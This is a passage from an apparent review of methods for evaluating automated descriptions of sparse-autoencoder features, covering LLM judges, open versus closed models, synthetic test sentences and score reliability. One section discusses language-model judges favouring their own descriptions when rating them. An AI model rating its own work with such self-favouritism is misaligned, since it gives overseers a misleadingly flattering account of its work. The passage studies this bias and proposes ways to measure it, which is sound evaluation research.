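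Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a harder kind of judgment in *From Input to Output*. They built an agent, a language model that chooses its own next steps and uses software tools, to describe what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the output and how the two are related. For example, one feature fires on "tourism" and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose developer is known for publishing its models' weights, wrote the descriptions and did the main ratings. These included a score from 1 to 5 for the stated relation, with 4 as the pass mark.

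Two members of the team also rated 40 features without seeing DeepSeek's scores or each other's. On whether the relation passed, DeepSeek agreed with one rater for 95.0 percent of the features and with the other for 92.5 percent, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (92.5 percent). But both raters were researchers who specialize in SAEs and helped design the system, so other readers might have judged the relations differently.

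OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with DeepSeek less often: when it rated the features from the full set of 250, their pass decisions matched for only 80.4 percent on the relation and 87.1 percent on the output description. Some of this difference is probably due to the samples, because the 40 features were chosen to include low, middle and high scores, while many in the full set were close to the pass mark. With a pass mark of 4 for the relation, 80 percent of the 250 features passed all of the study's tests, but with a pass mark of 5 only 16.4 percent did. About four-fifths of the features that passed therefore scored exactly 4 on the relation, and a judge one point stricter would have failed them.

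People also found some of these questions difficult. When the two researchers sorted the relations into three types, partly by whether the input and output express the same concept or merely related ones, they agreed on 70 percent. A judge cannot agree closely with both researchers when they disagree this often.

### A test without descriptions

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue that a feature is interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't, even if nobody can put the difference into words. They regard human evaluation as the gold standard and accept language models as judges only if the models' answers correlate strongly with people's.

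Their intruder test gives the judge five short texts with some tokens marked. Four activate the feature, and the marks show where. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and its marks are on random tokens. The judge has to identify the intruder, so random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. In each test, the four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the researchers can measure the coherence of strong and weak activations separately.

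The authors took the test themselves on 105 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 64 percent of the time overall and 78 percent of the time with the strongest activations. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, took the test on the same latents. The rank correlation between its scores and the human ones was 0.83, higher than in earlier work on rating SAE features, though Paulo and Belrose note that people and models in that work did not perform exactly the same task. The true correlation may be higher, because people saw only 10 to 20 tests for most latents. For a latent on which a person is right 64 percent of the time, a score from 15 tests has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 7 for Claude's 50 tests.

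People mostly scored higher than Claude. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring, because it suggests that language models are not succeeding by finding convoluted patterns that people would miss. The gap also means a judge's score may understate how interpretable a feature is to a person.

In the larger experiments, an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated 1,800 latents. Like the human raters, it did better with strong activations than with weak ones but stayed above chance throughout.

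They also gave the Llama model a harder version in which all five texts activate the feature, but one does so more strongly or more weakly than the rest. Llama found a weak example among the strongest ones 51 percent of the time, but found a strong example among weak ones only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The strong example is presumably the clearest case of the concept, so one of the weak examples looks more out of place. A judge can therefore make systematic errors that asking it more questions would not correct.

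The intruder test still needs a capable language model. As a cheaper alternative, Paulo and Belrose adapted embedding scoring, using a model with about 400 million parameters to measure whether texts that activate a feature are closer to each other than to other texts. Ready-made embedding models did poorly, perhaps because they did not handle the marks around active tokens correctly, so the researchers trained their own on examples from about 300 latents. An advantage of open models is that anyone with the weights can adapt them to an unusual task like this. But the training examples came only from latents that had already scored above 0.7 on fuzzing and detection, so the small model may do less well on features that are hard to describe.

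Neither method can show whether a description is correct, so they can't replace FADE or detection for a catalog of features with written labels. They are more useful for interpreting a bad score. If a judge can find the intruders for a feature but fails when it works from the description, the problem is probably the description.

### Which models write the best descriptions?

The explainer can also be open or closed. Puri and colleagues had six models describe SAE features of Gemma-2-2b and scored all the descriptions with FADE:

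| Explainer | Type | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Open | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Open | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

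GPT-4o scored highest on every metric except faithfulness, but its lead over the largest Llama was only 0.02 to 0.07. Closed models also did best in two earlier comparisons. GPT-4 had the highest scores in OpenAI's 2023 study, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the study by Paulo and colleagues.

Improving the prompt made about as much difference as using a better model. When Puri and colleagues increased the number of worked examples in the explainer's instructions from 2 to 20, clarity rose from 0.57 to 0.61. A team with a good open explainer could probably close much of the gap with closed models this way.

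Fine-tuning can also help a small open model beat a more general closed one at this narrow task. Transluce's explainer, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, outperformed GPT-4o mini, although Puri and colleagues suspect that training on simulation scores somewhat reduced the explainer's purity.

An expensive model is easier to justify for writing descriptions than for judging them. The explainer's prompt, with two worked examples, averages about 1,600 tokens per feature, while FADE's judge handles about 22,000. A team with a limited budget could pay for a strong closed explainer and run an open judge.

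### When one model writes and rates the descriptions

A model that rates its own descriptions might favor them. Liu and colleagues cite several papers on this problem, including *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). A judge could also interpret its own wording more accurately than other readers do. For example, if a model writes "formal closings" for a feature that fires on the last lines of letters, it may later take the phrase to mean letters, while another model might apply it to speeches or business deals.

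The risk is greater when the judge gives a rating than when it predicts which texts activate the feature. A lenient judge can raise a 1-to-5 score directly, as GPT-4o could in the study by Shi and colleagues, where it wrote the explanation and the score in the same answer. Leniency doesn't help in detection or in FADE's responsiveness test, because the judge isn't told which texts activate the feature and accepting too many lowers the score. Scores in those tests could still rise if the explainer and the judge interpret the wording in the same way.

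FADE's comparison of explainers provides some indirect evidence that its default judge, GPT-4o mini, doesn't strongly prefer its own descriptions. If it did, they should have scored highest. They came second to GPT-4o's on clarity, responsiveness and purity, and tied with the largest Llama's on responsiveness and purity. They did beat that Llama's on clarity, by 0.58 to 0.54. GPT-4o mini also writes the test sentences for the clarity score, which could favor descriptions in its own wording, but its descriptions may also be clearer. The comparison can't rule out a preference for OpenAI's models in general.

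The check by Liu and colleagues with GPT-5.6-Sol is more direct because a second model rates descriptions that DeepSeek both wrote and approved. But they report only how often the judges agreed. If most disagreements were over descriptions that DeepSeek passed and GPT-5.6-Sol failed, that would suggest favoritism, while disagreements in both directions would look more like ordinary noise.

Their agent also raises a different problem, because it revises its descriptions for up to ten rounds to get them to pass. The share of features passing all the tests rose from 8 to 80 percent over these rounds. Much of the improvement is probably real, but repeated attempts also give a poor description more chances to pass by mistake. If the judge wrongly passed a poor description 10 percent of the time, and its errors were independent between rounds, the chance of at least one mistaken pass in ten rounds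 would be 65 percent. Using a separate judge to rate the final version would reduce this problem, whether or not the first judge favors its own writing.

Researchers can measure self-preference directly by having two models rate their own descriptions and each other's. Suppose model A gives its own descriptions an average of 0.70 and model B's 0.66. Model B gives A's descriptions 0.64 and its own 0.66. A's descriptions are then ahead by 0.04 when A is the judge and behind by 0.02 when B is. The difference of 0.06 can't come from one model writing better descriptions or from one judge being more generous, because both effects cancel out in the subtraction. It would show that the models do better with their own descriptions, but not whether the cause is favoritism or a better understanding of the wording.

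### Price, privacy and repeatability

FADE's judge costs about $4.20 per thousand features with GPT-4o mini. Puri and colleagues base this estimate on about 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per feature, at $0.15 and $0.60 per million. At that rate, rating every neuron in Gemma-2-2b would cost about $1,000, or $10,000 with a judge ten times as expensive.

An open model has no fee per token, but it needs a GPU. Rating a thousand features takes about 22 million tokens, which costs $4.20 with GPT-4o mini. At $1 per GPU hour, the same money pays for 4.2 hours on one GPU, so an open judge would have to process about 1,450 tokens per second to match that price. This may be realistic, because most of the tokens are input, which a model processes much faster than output. But a 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights takes up about 35 gigabytes, which leaves little working space on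 the 40-gigabyte GPUs that Puri and colleagues used. Renting a second GPU would double the speed required.

For a test like FADE, the difference in price is therefore small, especially since running the subject model cost several times as much as running the judge. Price matters more for an agent like the one Liu and colleagues built, which uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, 34 times as many as FADE's judge. At that volume, a modest difference in price per token could decide which model a team can afford.

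Surprisal scoring requires the probability that the judge assigns to every token of an existing passage, and intervention scoring requires the probability it assigns to a given description. Anyone can compute these probabilities with an open model. Commercial chat services generally return at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens in their own output, which is not enough for either test.

An open judge can also run on a team's own computers. This matters when the evaluation dataset is confidential, such as a hospital's clinical notes, because using a closed judge would mean sending hundreds of sentences per feature to an outside company. A commercial model may also refuse to write or rate text on harmful subjects, such as bomb-making instructions. Features that respond to such text could then go unrated, although safety researchers most need ratings for them.

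The strongest argument for an open judge may be that other researchers can use the same one later, as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights. Puri and colleagues name the exact version of their default judge, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, but once OpenAI stops offering it, nobody can rate new descriptions with the same judge. Jin and colleagues list their use of GPT-5-mini as a limit on reproducibility for this reason, even though its ratings agreed well with GPT-5's.

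An open judge can still give different answers if a second team compresses the weights differently or runs the model with different software. A paper should therefore report the compression method and software, along with the model's name and the exact prompt. Teams that use a closed judge can make their results easier to check by publishing every rating. Other researchers could then recalculate the scores with a new formula, or rate some of the same sentences with a new judge to see how much the choice of judge matters.

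### Which judges do researchers use now?

Papers from 2026 use both old and new judges. Some use recent models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but Paulo and Belrose used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and Korznikov and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. Even Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for a steering experiment, because the official procedure for the AxBench benchmark specifies it. Keeping an old judge makes new results easier to compare with earlier ones, but it also repeats any errors that judge makes.

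The same experiment shows how changing the judge can make results hard to compare. An earlier study had found that one way of selecting features improved steering in Gemma-2-9B, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. Liu and colleagues found no such improvement in Gemma-2-2b with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They warn that judges differ in how they score repetitive or only partly steered text, which could change the ranking of methods. But the steered model, the instructions and the rule for choosing the steering strength also differed between the studies, so they could not tell how much the judge had contributed.

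Neither Jin and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues repeat FADE's comparison on a range of newer open and closed models. The disagreement between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol does not show which was right. Since an open model from 2024 came close to GPT-4o mini at rating sentences, newer open models are probably good enough for that task. It is less clear how they compare with closed models on harder judgments, such as whether a feature's input and output are meaningfully related.

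A team can check this on its own data by having people rate some of the sentences. The sample should include several hundred that don't express the concept, because errors on those distort the scores most. With 400 such sentences, a judge's error rate of about 7 percent would have a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a difference as large as the one between GPT-4o mini and the largest Llama in FADE's comparison, but not a much smaller one.

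## What do synthetic test sentences add, and how can they mislead?

If a feature's description is right, sentences written to fit it should activate the feature. This test is most useful for catching descriptions that are too broad, because the generator (the model that writes the sentences) will probably produce some sentences that fit the description but leave the feature at zero.

Natural text often misses these errors, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show with a simple case. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's simulation test used ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. If a fraction f of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

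1 − (1 − f)⁵ ≈ 5f

If "2001" appears in one passage per thousand, this is about 0.5 percent, so the faulty description would look perfect in nearly every test. A model asked to write about the years 2000 and 2001 would mention 2001 in roughly half its sentences, which would make the error obvious.

### Errors in GPT-4's neuron descriptions

Huang and colleagues used synthetic sentences to test GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activations. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. On average, the neuron fired on only 64 percent of these sentences.

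The researchers also tested the descriptions in the other direction. They searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged that only 50 percent of the activating words fit the description. They call this figure recall and the earlier one precision, because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires. FADE defines purity the other way around, with the activation predicting the concept, so the researchers' recall is closer to purity than their precision is.

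One neuron's description was "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in some sentences but not on "Thursday" at the start of one. The description left out that the day had to follow the word "on", and the neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". Natural text about weekdays would probably have hidden this, because people so often write "on Wednesday".

These error rates depend partly on counting any activation above zero as firing, which made a weak response to an unrelated word as much of an error as a strong one. The same rule makes the 64 percent figure more striking, since the neuron needed only a trace of activation to pass. The team checked the generated sentences by hand, found more than 95 percent valid and removed the rest, so bad sentences are unlikely to explain the errors.

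Simulation scores did not predict the descriptions' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The correlation between the two was −0.1. However, all 300 descriptions had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, so the correlation is weak evidence of whether a description at 0.8 is better than one at 0.3.

### How FADE writes its sentences

For each feature, Puri and colleagues send the judge 15 requests, each with the feature's description and instructions to write a list of texts that vary in style, tone, context, length and structure. The texts must be clearly connected to the concept but need not name it. For "Irony", for example, the judge should write ironic remarks, and for "German language" it should write German. One sample text in the prompt contains deliberate typos, presumably to discourage the judge from writing only polished prose.

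The researchers remove duplicates before calculating clarity. They don't report how many texts a request produces, but their estimate of 2,000 output tokens per feature allows at most 80 sentences of 25 tokens.

For an SAE feature that rarely fires, clarity is close to the share of synthetic sentences that activate it, as long as the formula counts ties as half. If 20 of 50 sentences activate the feature, its clarity is about 0.4. A low score therefore means that someone who used the description to write text meant to activate the feature would usually fail.

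### Natural and generated negatives

FADE takes its negatives, the texts without the concept, from the natural dataset. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) instead used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a closed Google model, to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. A description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five than on the neutral five.

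Puri and colleagues don't use generated negatives because a model told to avoid a concept may write unnaturally. It might hint at the concept anyway, or choose subjects as remote from it as possible. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ask for remote subjects, telling Gemini that the neutral sentences should be "completely unrelated" to the description. Such negatives make the test easy. If the description is "the word 'belt'" and the neutral sentences are about volcanoes, the test can't show whether the feature also fires on braces and buckles.

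Generated negatives can be a much harder test if they stay close to the concept. Huang and colleagues studied a neuron described as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as a lottery win that was a "minor" or a "major" turning point in someone's life. The neuron's activations were similar for both, so it apparently responded to the size of a change, whether minor or major. The team inspected 100 descriptions whose neurons had fired on text the descriptions didn't cover, and at least six had this problem with opposites. Random natural sentences would rarely include such close pairs.

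The rule for passing also affects how strict the test is. Suppose an SAE feature has a 20 percent chance of firing on each of five sentences written from its description and never fires on the neutral ones. A single activation raises the average enough to pass, so the description would pass 67 percent of the time, even though its clarity would be only about 0.2. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no result may oversimplify how features behave.

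Pass rates on synthetic sentences also mean different things for neurons and SAE features. A neuron has some activation on most text, so even an unrelated description should pass about half the time. An SAE feature would usually be at zero on all ten sentences if the description were unrelated, and the description would fail because a tie does not count as a pass. This explains how some sets of SAE descriptions could have pass rates as low as 6 percent, and it makes the 86 percent for one set of Llama neuron descriptions less impressive.

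### When a feature responds to the writing

In FADE, a model writes the texts that contain the concept, while people wrote nearly all the others, so the two groups differ in style as well as subject. A neuron that fires more on tidy, complete sentences than on ordinary web text would get a high clarity score with any description. Because clarity takes the absolute value, a neuron that fires less on tidy sentences would also get a high score.

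The length of the synthetic texts could have the same effect. The pipeline records the highest activation in each text, and a longer text is more likely to contain a high one. If a neuron's activations varied randomly from token to token, a 50-token synthetic text would have a higher maximum than a 25-token natural sentence two-thirds of the time. Even an unrelated description would then have a clarity of 0.33. Length matters less for SAE features because they are zero on most tokens. It could therefore partly explain why neurons have higher clarity than SAE features, though Puri and colleagues do not report the lengths of the synthetic texts.

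A simple control would be to score each feature on sentences written for a different feature's description. If the scores are still well above zero, the style or length of the writing is affecting the result, and researchers could subtract this baseline. Huang and colleagues ran a similar control by pairing descriptions with randomly chosen neurons. The average F1 score was 0.00, so generated style alone seldom activated those neurons. This is only partly reassuring for FADE, because it compares ranks and can pick up shifts too small to activate a neuron.

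The judge could also rewrite natural sentences from the evaluation dataset to express the concept, changing as little as possible. The originals would serve as negatives with nearly the same style and length. This would work better for single words than for broad subjects, which are hard to insert into an unrelated sentence.

### Input and output tests

Sentences written from a feature's description test what activates the feature, but not how it affects the model's output. One feature in the study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues activates mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. A reader would need both facts to guess that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

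For their output test, the researchers gave the subject model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". The model continued each prompt for up to 25 tokens with the feature held at each of four strengths, producing 12 texts. They did the same with two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

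They compared descriptions based on the texts that most activate a feature, as in most pipelines, with descriptions based on the tokens that the feature most promotes or suppresses. Researchers can calculate those tokens from the model's weights without running any text through it. They also gave the explainer both kinds of evidence at once. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test for three groups of SAE features. The groups differ in whether the SAE reads the residual stream, which is the model's running state, or the output of an MLP block, which contains neurons.

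| SAE features | Activating texts: input / output | Promoted tokens: input / output | Both: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 62.1 / 45.8 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 59.6 / 47.2 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 51.2 / 38.1 |

Using both kinds of evidence improved results on the input test in every group. Part of the improvement may come from the form of the descriptions. The researchers suspect that longer, more informative descriptions do better because the generator is more likely to write a sentence with at least one activating token. A description that listed many loosely related words could benefit in the same way without being more accurate.

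The output results in the table differ by only a few points, roughly their margins of error. The advantage of promoted tokens was clearer for residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, where descriptions based on output passed the output test about 55 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for descriptions based on activating texts. Even these figures are not far above the 33 percent expected from guessing, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the test as fairly noisy.

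The team also used generated text to try to activate SAE features of Gemma-2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead. For each of 1,850 such features, Gemini wrote 150 sentences from output-based descriptions, and the researchers built another 1,450 sequences by randomly combining tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. Of these features, 62 percent of those in the residual stream and 9 percent of those in the MLP activated on at least one prompt.

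This shows that many "dead" features can fire, but it is weaker evidence that they mean something. Of the 576 features that fired, 423 did so on a prompt of only two tokens (the start-of-text marker and one sampled token). Models can behave unusually at the very start of a text, and 1,600 attempts leave many chances for a feature to fire by accident. Gemini's sentences accounted for only 70 of the features that fired, or about 4 percent of all the features tested.

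### When the text fits but the feature does not fire

A low clarity score could mean that the description is wrong or that the feature responds erratically. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided the first problem by not using a description. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activated a feature, with the active tokens marked, and asked it to write similar texts, keeping whatever the examples had in common and varying only what differed among them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the roughly ten new texts that activate it.

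Their main test used an SAE with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 met their requirements, and 1,347 of these also scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated interpretability test. Most of those 1,347 features were sensitive, but 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

Some features must have scored low by chance, because each was tested on only ten texts. If all 1,347 features had an 80 percent chance of firing on each text, about 44 would fire on five or fewer. Almost none would fire on two or fewer, so the 23 features that scored that low need another explanation.

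To see whether the generator was at fault, people rated 62 texts that had failed to activate the feature they were written for. These were mixed with genuine activating examples and texts written for other features, and the raters did not know which was which. They considered 79 percent of the failed texts and 83 percent of the genuine examples indistinguishable from the feature's examples. This is good evidence that the failed texts looked right to people, but a feature could still follow a narrow rule that both the generator and the raters missed.

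One known cause is feature absorption. When an SAE has a general feature for mathematics and a specific one for algebra, training for sparsity can keep the general feature from activating on algebra, because the specific one already covers it. "Mathematics" is then a natural description of the general feature, but sentences about algebra will not activate it. Absorption may become more common as SAEs grow, which would fit another of the study's findings, that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

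In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues found that adding an automated description to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to descriptions that were too general or imprecise. FADE gives the judge only the description, so the same problem should affect it more.

This loss cannot be measured fairly by comparing the sensitivity of about 0.93 in the 65,000-feature SAEs with the clarity of 0.46 that Puri and colleagues report for an SAE of the same size. The two studies used different layers, and Tian and colleagues excluded 51 percent of the features at that size. If every excluded feature had a sensitivity of zero, the overall average would also be about 0.46. A fair comparison would use texts written from descriptions and texts written from examples for the same features. If only the texts based on examples activated a feature, its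 description would need revision.

### What generators write badly

All four studies mainly used closed generators: GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1-mini. None compared how well open and closed models write test sentences, so readers mostly have to infer which generator is best.

Synthetic sentences may lack variety because a model given the same request 15 times can return to the same few ideas. Removing exact duplicates still leaves near-duplicates. Tian and colleagues found that asking for all the texts at once produced more variety than asking for them separately. Even so, 27.9 percent of pairs of generated texts shared at least two consecutive tokens up to the active one, compared with 18.0 percent of pairs of genuine examples. GPT-4.1-mini wrote texts comparable to those of the larger GPT-4.1, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano struggled, so the generator's capability matters.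 There is no equivalent test for open models. Having an open and a closed model each write some of the sentences would add variety and show whether the score depends on which model wrote them.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tell the generator to include the description's own words and to interpret it literally. A feature that fires only on the word "ironic" could then pass with the description "irony", because sentences such as "How ironic!" would activate it. With FADE's prompt, a correct description could fail instead. If a feature for the word "belt" is described simply as "belt", a creative judge might leave out the word and write about trousers that need holding up, which would not activate the feature. Writing some sentences with the obvious words and some without them, then scoring the two groups separately, would reveal both errors. The generator would need to follow instructions closely,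 which either an open or a closed model could do.

A generator given English instructions will probably write in English, so a feature that fires only on English greetings could still pass with the description "greetings". Requesting several languages would fix this if the generator writes them well. That depends more on its training than on whether its weights are public, and none of these studies tested it.

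When asked to write test sentences on a harmful subject, a commercial model may refuse or write something else, such as a warning about weapons instead of instructions for making them. The warning is worse for a rating than a refusal, because it can be mistaken for a valid test sentence. A feature that detects requests for weapon-making instructions would correctly stay inactive on the warning, so its description would get a low score even though it is accurate. Open models can refuse too, but researchers can choose or modify one that doesn't, so they seem more promising for harmful subjects. These studies give no refusal rates for either kind of model, however. Using existing collections of harmful requests would avoid the problem.

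**Long contexts.** Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature that activates on references to something the text has already mentioned. To activate it, a generator must introduce a person or thing and then refer back to it. Tian and colleagues had to exclude many features that may depend on context. They cut each activating example to ten tokens on either side of the active token, and kept a feature only if at least 90 percent of its shortened examples still activated it. In SAEs with a million features, 79 percent of features failed this test. The study's sensitivity scores therefore apply mainly to features that need little context.

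Even among the retained features, generated texts failed more often when five or fewer tokens came before the one that should have activated the feature. About 30 percent of the texts placed that token this early. Asking the generator for a full paragraph with the concept near the end would help. A strong closed model may write more coherent long passages than a small open one, but no published comparison shows this for feature testing.

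**Odd formatting.** Some features respond to line breaks, indentation or the marker that begins a text. Tian and colleagues tell the generator about such features and show it line breaks as visible symbols. For exact patterns, a short program is more reliable than either kind of model. Huang and colleagues used one to check descriptions about spelling, because GPT-3.5 processes tokens rather than letters and made most of its mistakes on those descriptions. A program can also insert control tokens that a commercial service would not return, and it can produce pairs of texts that differ only in whether they contain the pattern.

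## How much of a score reflects the pipeline rather than the feature?

Even when the feature, the description and the judge stay the same, a score depends on which texts the researchers pick for the test, how they cut them, and which tokens they mark. Papers often cover these choices in a line or two, but they can change scores by more than the differences the scores are meant to measure.

### How researchers draw the test texts

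For each feature, FADE's judge rates the 50 sentences with the strongest activations and 450 from lower in the range. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for comparing SAE designs, includes a version of detection that uses only 14 texts per latent. Two are the texts that activate the latent most, two are sampled in a way that favors stronger activations, and ten are random. GPT-4o mini is the judge, and the score is the share of its answers that are correct.

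If none of the ten random texts activates the latent, a judge that ignores the description and always answers "no" is right 10 times out of 14, or 71 percent. A score of 86 percent, or 12 out of 14, is therefore halfway between that baseline and a perfect score. With balanced accuracy, the same judge would score 50 percent.

The baseline also depends on how often a latent fires. If one of the ten random texts activates the latent, always answering "no" scores 64 percent. An SAE whose latents fire often therefore has a lower baseline than one whose latents fire rarely, even if its descriptions are just as good.

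To see how much the choice of texts matters, suppose a judge given a latent's description accepts 90 percent of the texts that activate the latent most strongly, 60 percent of the texts from the weighted draw, and 50 percent of texts spread evenly over the whole activation range. It also correctly rejects 95 percent of texts on which the latent is inactive. SAEBench's method would give an average score of 0.89. Balanced accuracy on the same 14 texts would be 0.85. If the activating texts were instead spread evenly over the whole range, balanced accuracy would be 0.73.

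With 14 texts, one changed answer moves a latent's score by 7 percentage points. This matters little for SAEBench's main purpose, since the benchmark averages scores across a thousand latents, but it makes a single score a poor guide to whether that latent is interpretable. Even with averaging, Karvonen and colleagues note that automated interpretability scores often do not clearly distinguish SAE designs.

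### Changing one choice at a time

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much several of these choices matter by changing one at a time and scoring the features again. The subject models were Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, each with an SAE trained on the Pile. The researchers used four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity. They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment and made four kinds of change:

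- **Corpus.** They wrote and tested new descriptions on the Pile, on the web corpus C4, on Wikipedia and on computer code from GitHub. Each corpus had 10,000 texts of 32 tokens.
- **Draw.** They picked ten texts at random from the hundred that activated the feature most, and did this five times.
- **Explainer.** Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini each described the features from the same ten texts.
- **Wording.** Gemini Flash rewrote each description three times without changing its meaning, and the judge scored all four versions on the same texts.

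Gemini Flash was the judge throughout. To measure how consistent the scores were, the team used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The ICC is close to 1 if each feature keeps roughly the same score when the pipeline changes, and close to 0 if knowing the feature barely helps to predict the score. Suppose feature A scores 0.8 and 0.9 in two draws, while feature B scores 0.3 and 0.2. Nearly all the variation is between the features, and the ICC is 0.97. If A scores 0.8 and then 0.2, while B scores 0.3 and then 0.9, knowing the feature does not help to predict the score, and the estimate falls below zero. The researchers call values under 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

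The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

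Rewording a description had little effect on simulation and detection scores. So the judge can answer consistently when given the same texts, at least on those two tests. But choosing new texts from the same corpus made simulation and purity scores almost completely inconsistent.

In all five draws for one Pythia feature, the explainer described it in nearly the same words, as responding to algebraic equations. Its detection score was always 0.65, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The descriptions were too similar to explain this range, so the texts used for the test were probably responsible. Similar descriptions from run to run therefore do not show that their scores are stable.

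The team also checked whether the same features scored highest each time, which matters to anyone choosing the best features for further study. For two lists of the k highest-scoring features, they divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. They then divided this overlap by the overlap expected by chance, k / (2N − k) for N features, and called the result the lift.

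With 250 features, two random top-ten lists have an expected overlap of about 0.02. Lift is the observed overlap divided by this expected overlap, so identical lists have a lift of 49. Between draws, the lift for simulation was 0.82 for Pythia and 0.97 for Apertus, so the top ten features in one draw were no more likely than other features to be in the top ten in the next. After rewording, the detection lists shared about nine features out of ten.

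### Why repeated draws disagree

The five draws were not as independent as they should have been. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across them. If luck had affected each feature separately, it would have mostly cancelled out over more than 200 features, and the averages would have been almost the same. The draws also ranked in the same order for Apertus, with similar averages, and purity matched between the two models in the same way. Something in the procedure probably affected every feature alike, such as a random seed that picked the same ranks from each feature's list of top texts.

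Shifting all scores together does not change which features score best, but this form of the ICC counts the shift as inconsistency. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the ICC would still be poor without these shifts, at about 0.12 for both simulation and purity in Pythia and no more than about 0.04 in Apertus. The lift depends only on rankings, so the shifts can't explain why it was near chance.

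A more likely cause is that each score came from too little text. The paper describes the usual simulation, with a prediction for every token, but the prompt it prints calls for only one number per text. If each score is a correlation over ten texts, it will vary widely by chance. The correlation between ten pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of 0.33, and the scores of different Pythia features within a draw had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35. The texts also came from the top of each feature's activation range, where the values may be too similar for a judge to rank.

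Purity may have the same problem. Values such as 0.639 and 0.679 recur for different features in both subject models, as would happen if each score came from only a few texts. The poor results therefore do not show that FADE's purity, which uses 500 sentences, is equally unstable. Nobody appears to have repeated FADE's own sampling.

Detection used ten activating texts and ten others, so each answer was worth 0.05 of the score. Within a draw, the standard deviation between features was also about 0.05. Two features therefore typically differed by about one answer, and a list of the top ten must have depended partly on how the code broke ties.

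Both yes-or-no tests also worked unusually badly here. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.70 for detection and 0.51 to 0.57 for fuzzing, where guessing gives 0.5. By comparison, Korznikov and colleagues reported an average detection score of 0.90 for a trained SAE. The detection prompt may be part of the cause, because it includes an instruction to answer 0 if "the tokens are mislabeled", although a detection test has no marked tokens. A test on which nearly every feature scores close to chance can't rank features reliably, however carefully researchers choose the texts. The low ICCs for fuzzing are therefore weak evidence against fuzzing in general.

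### Does the pipeline matter more than the SAE?

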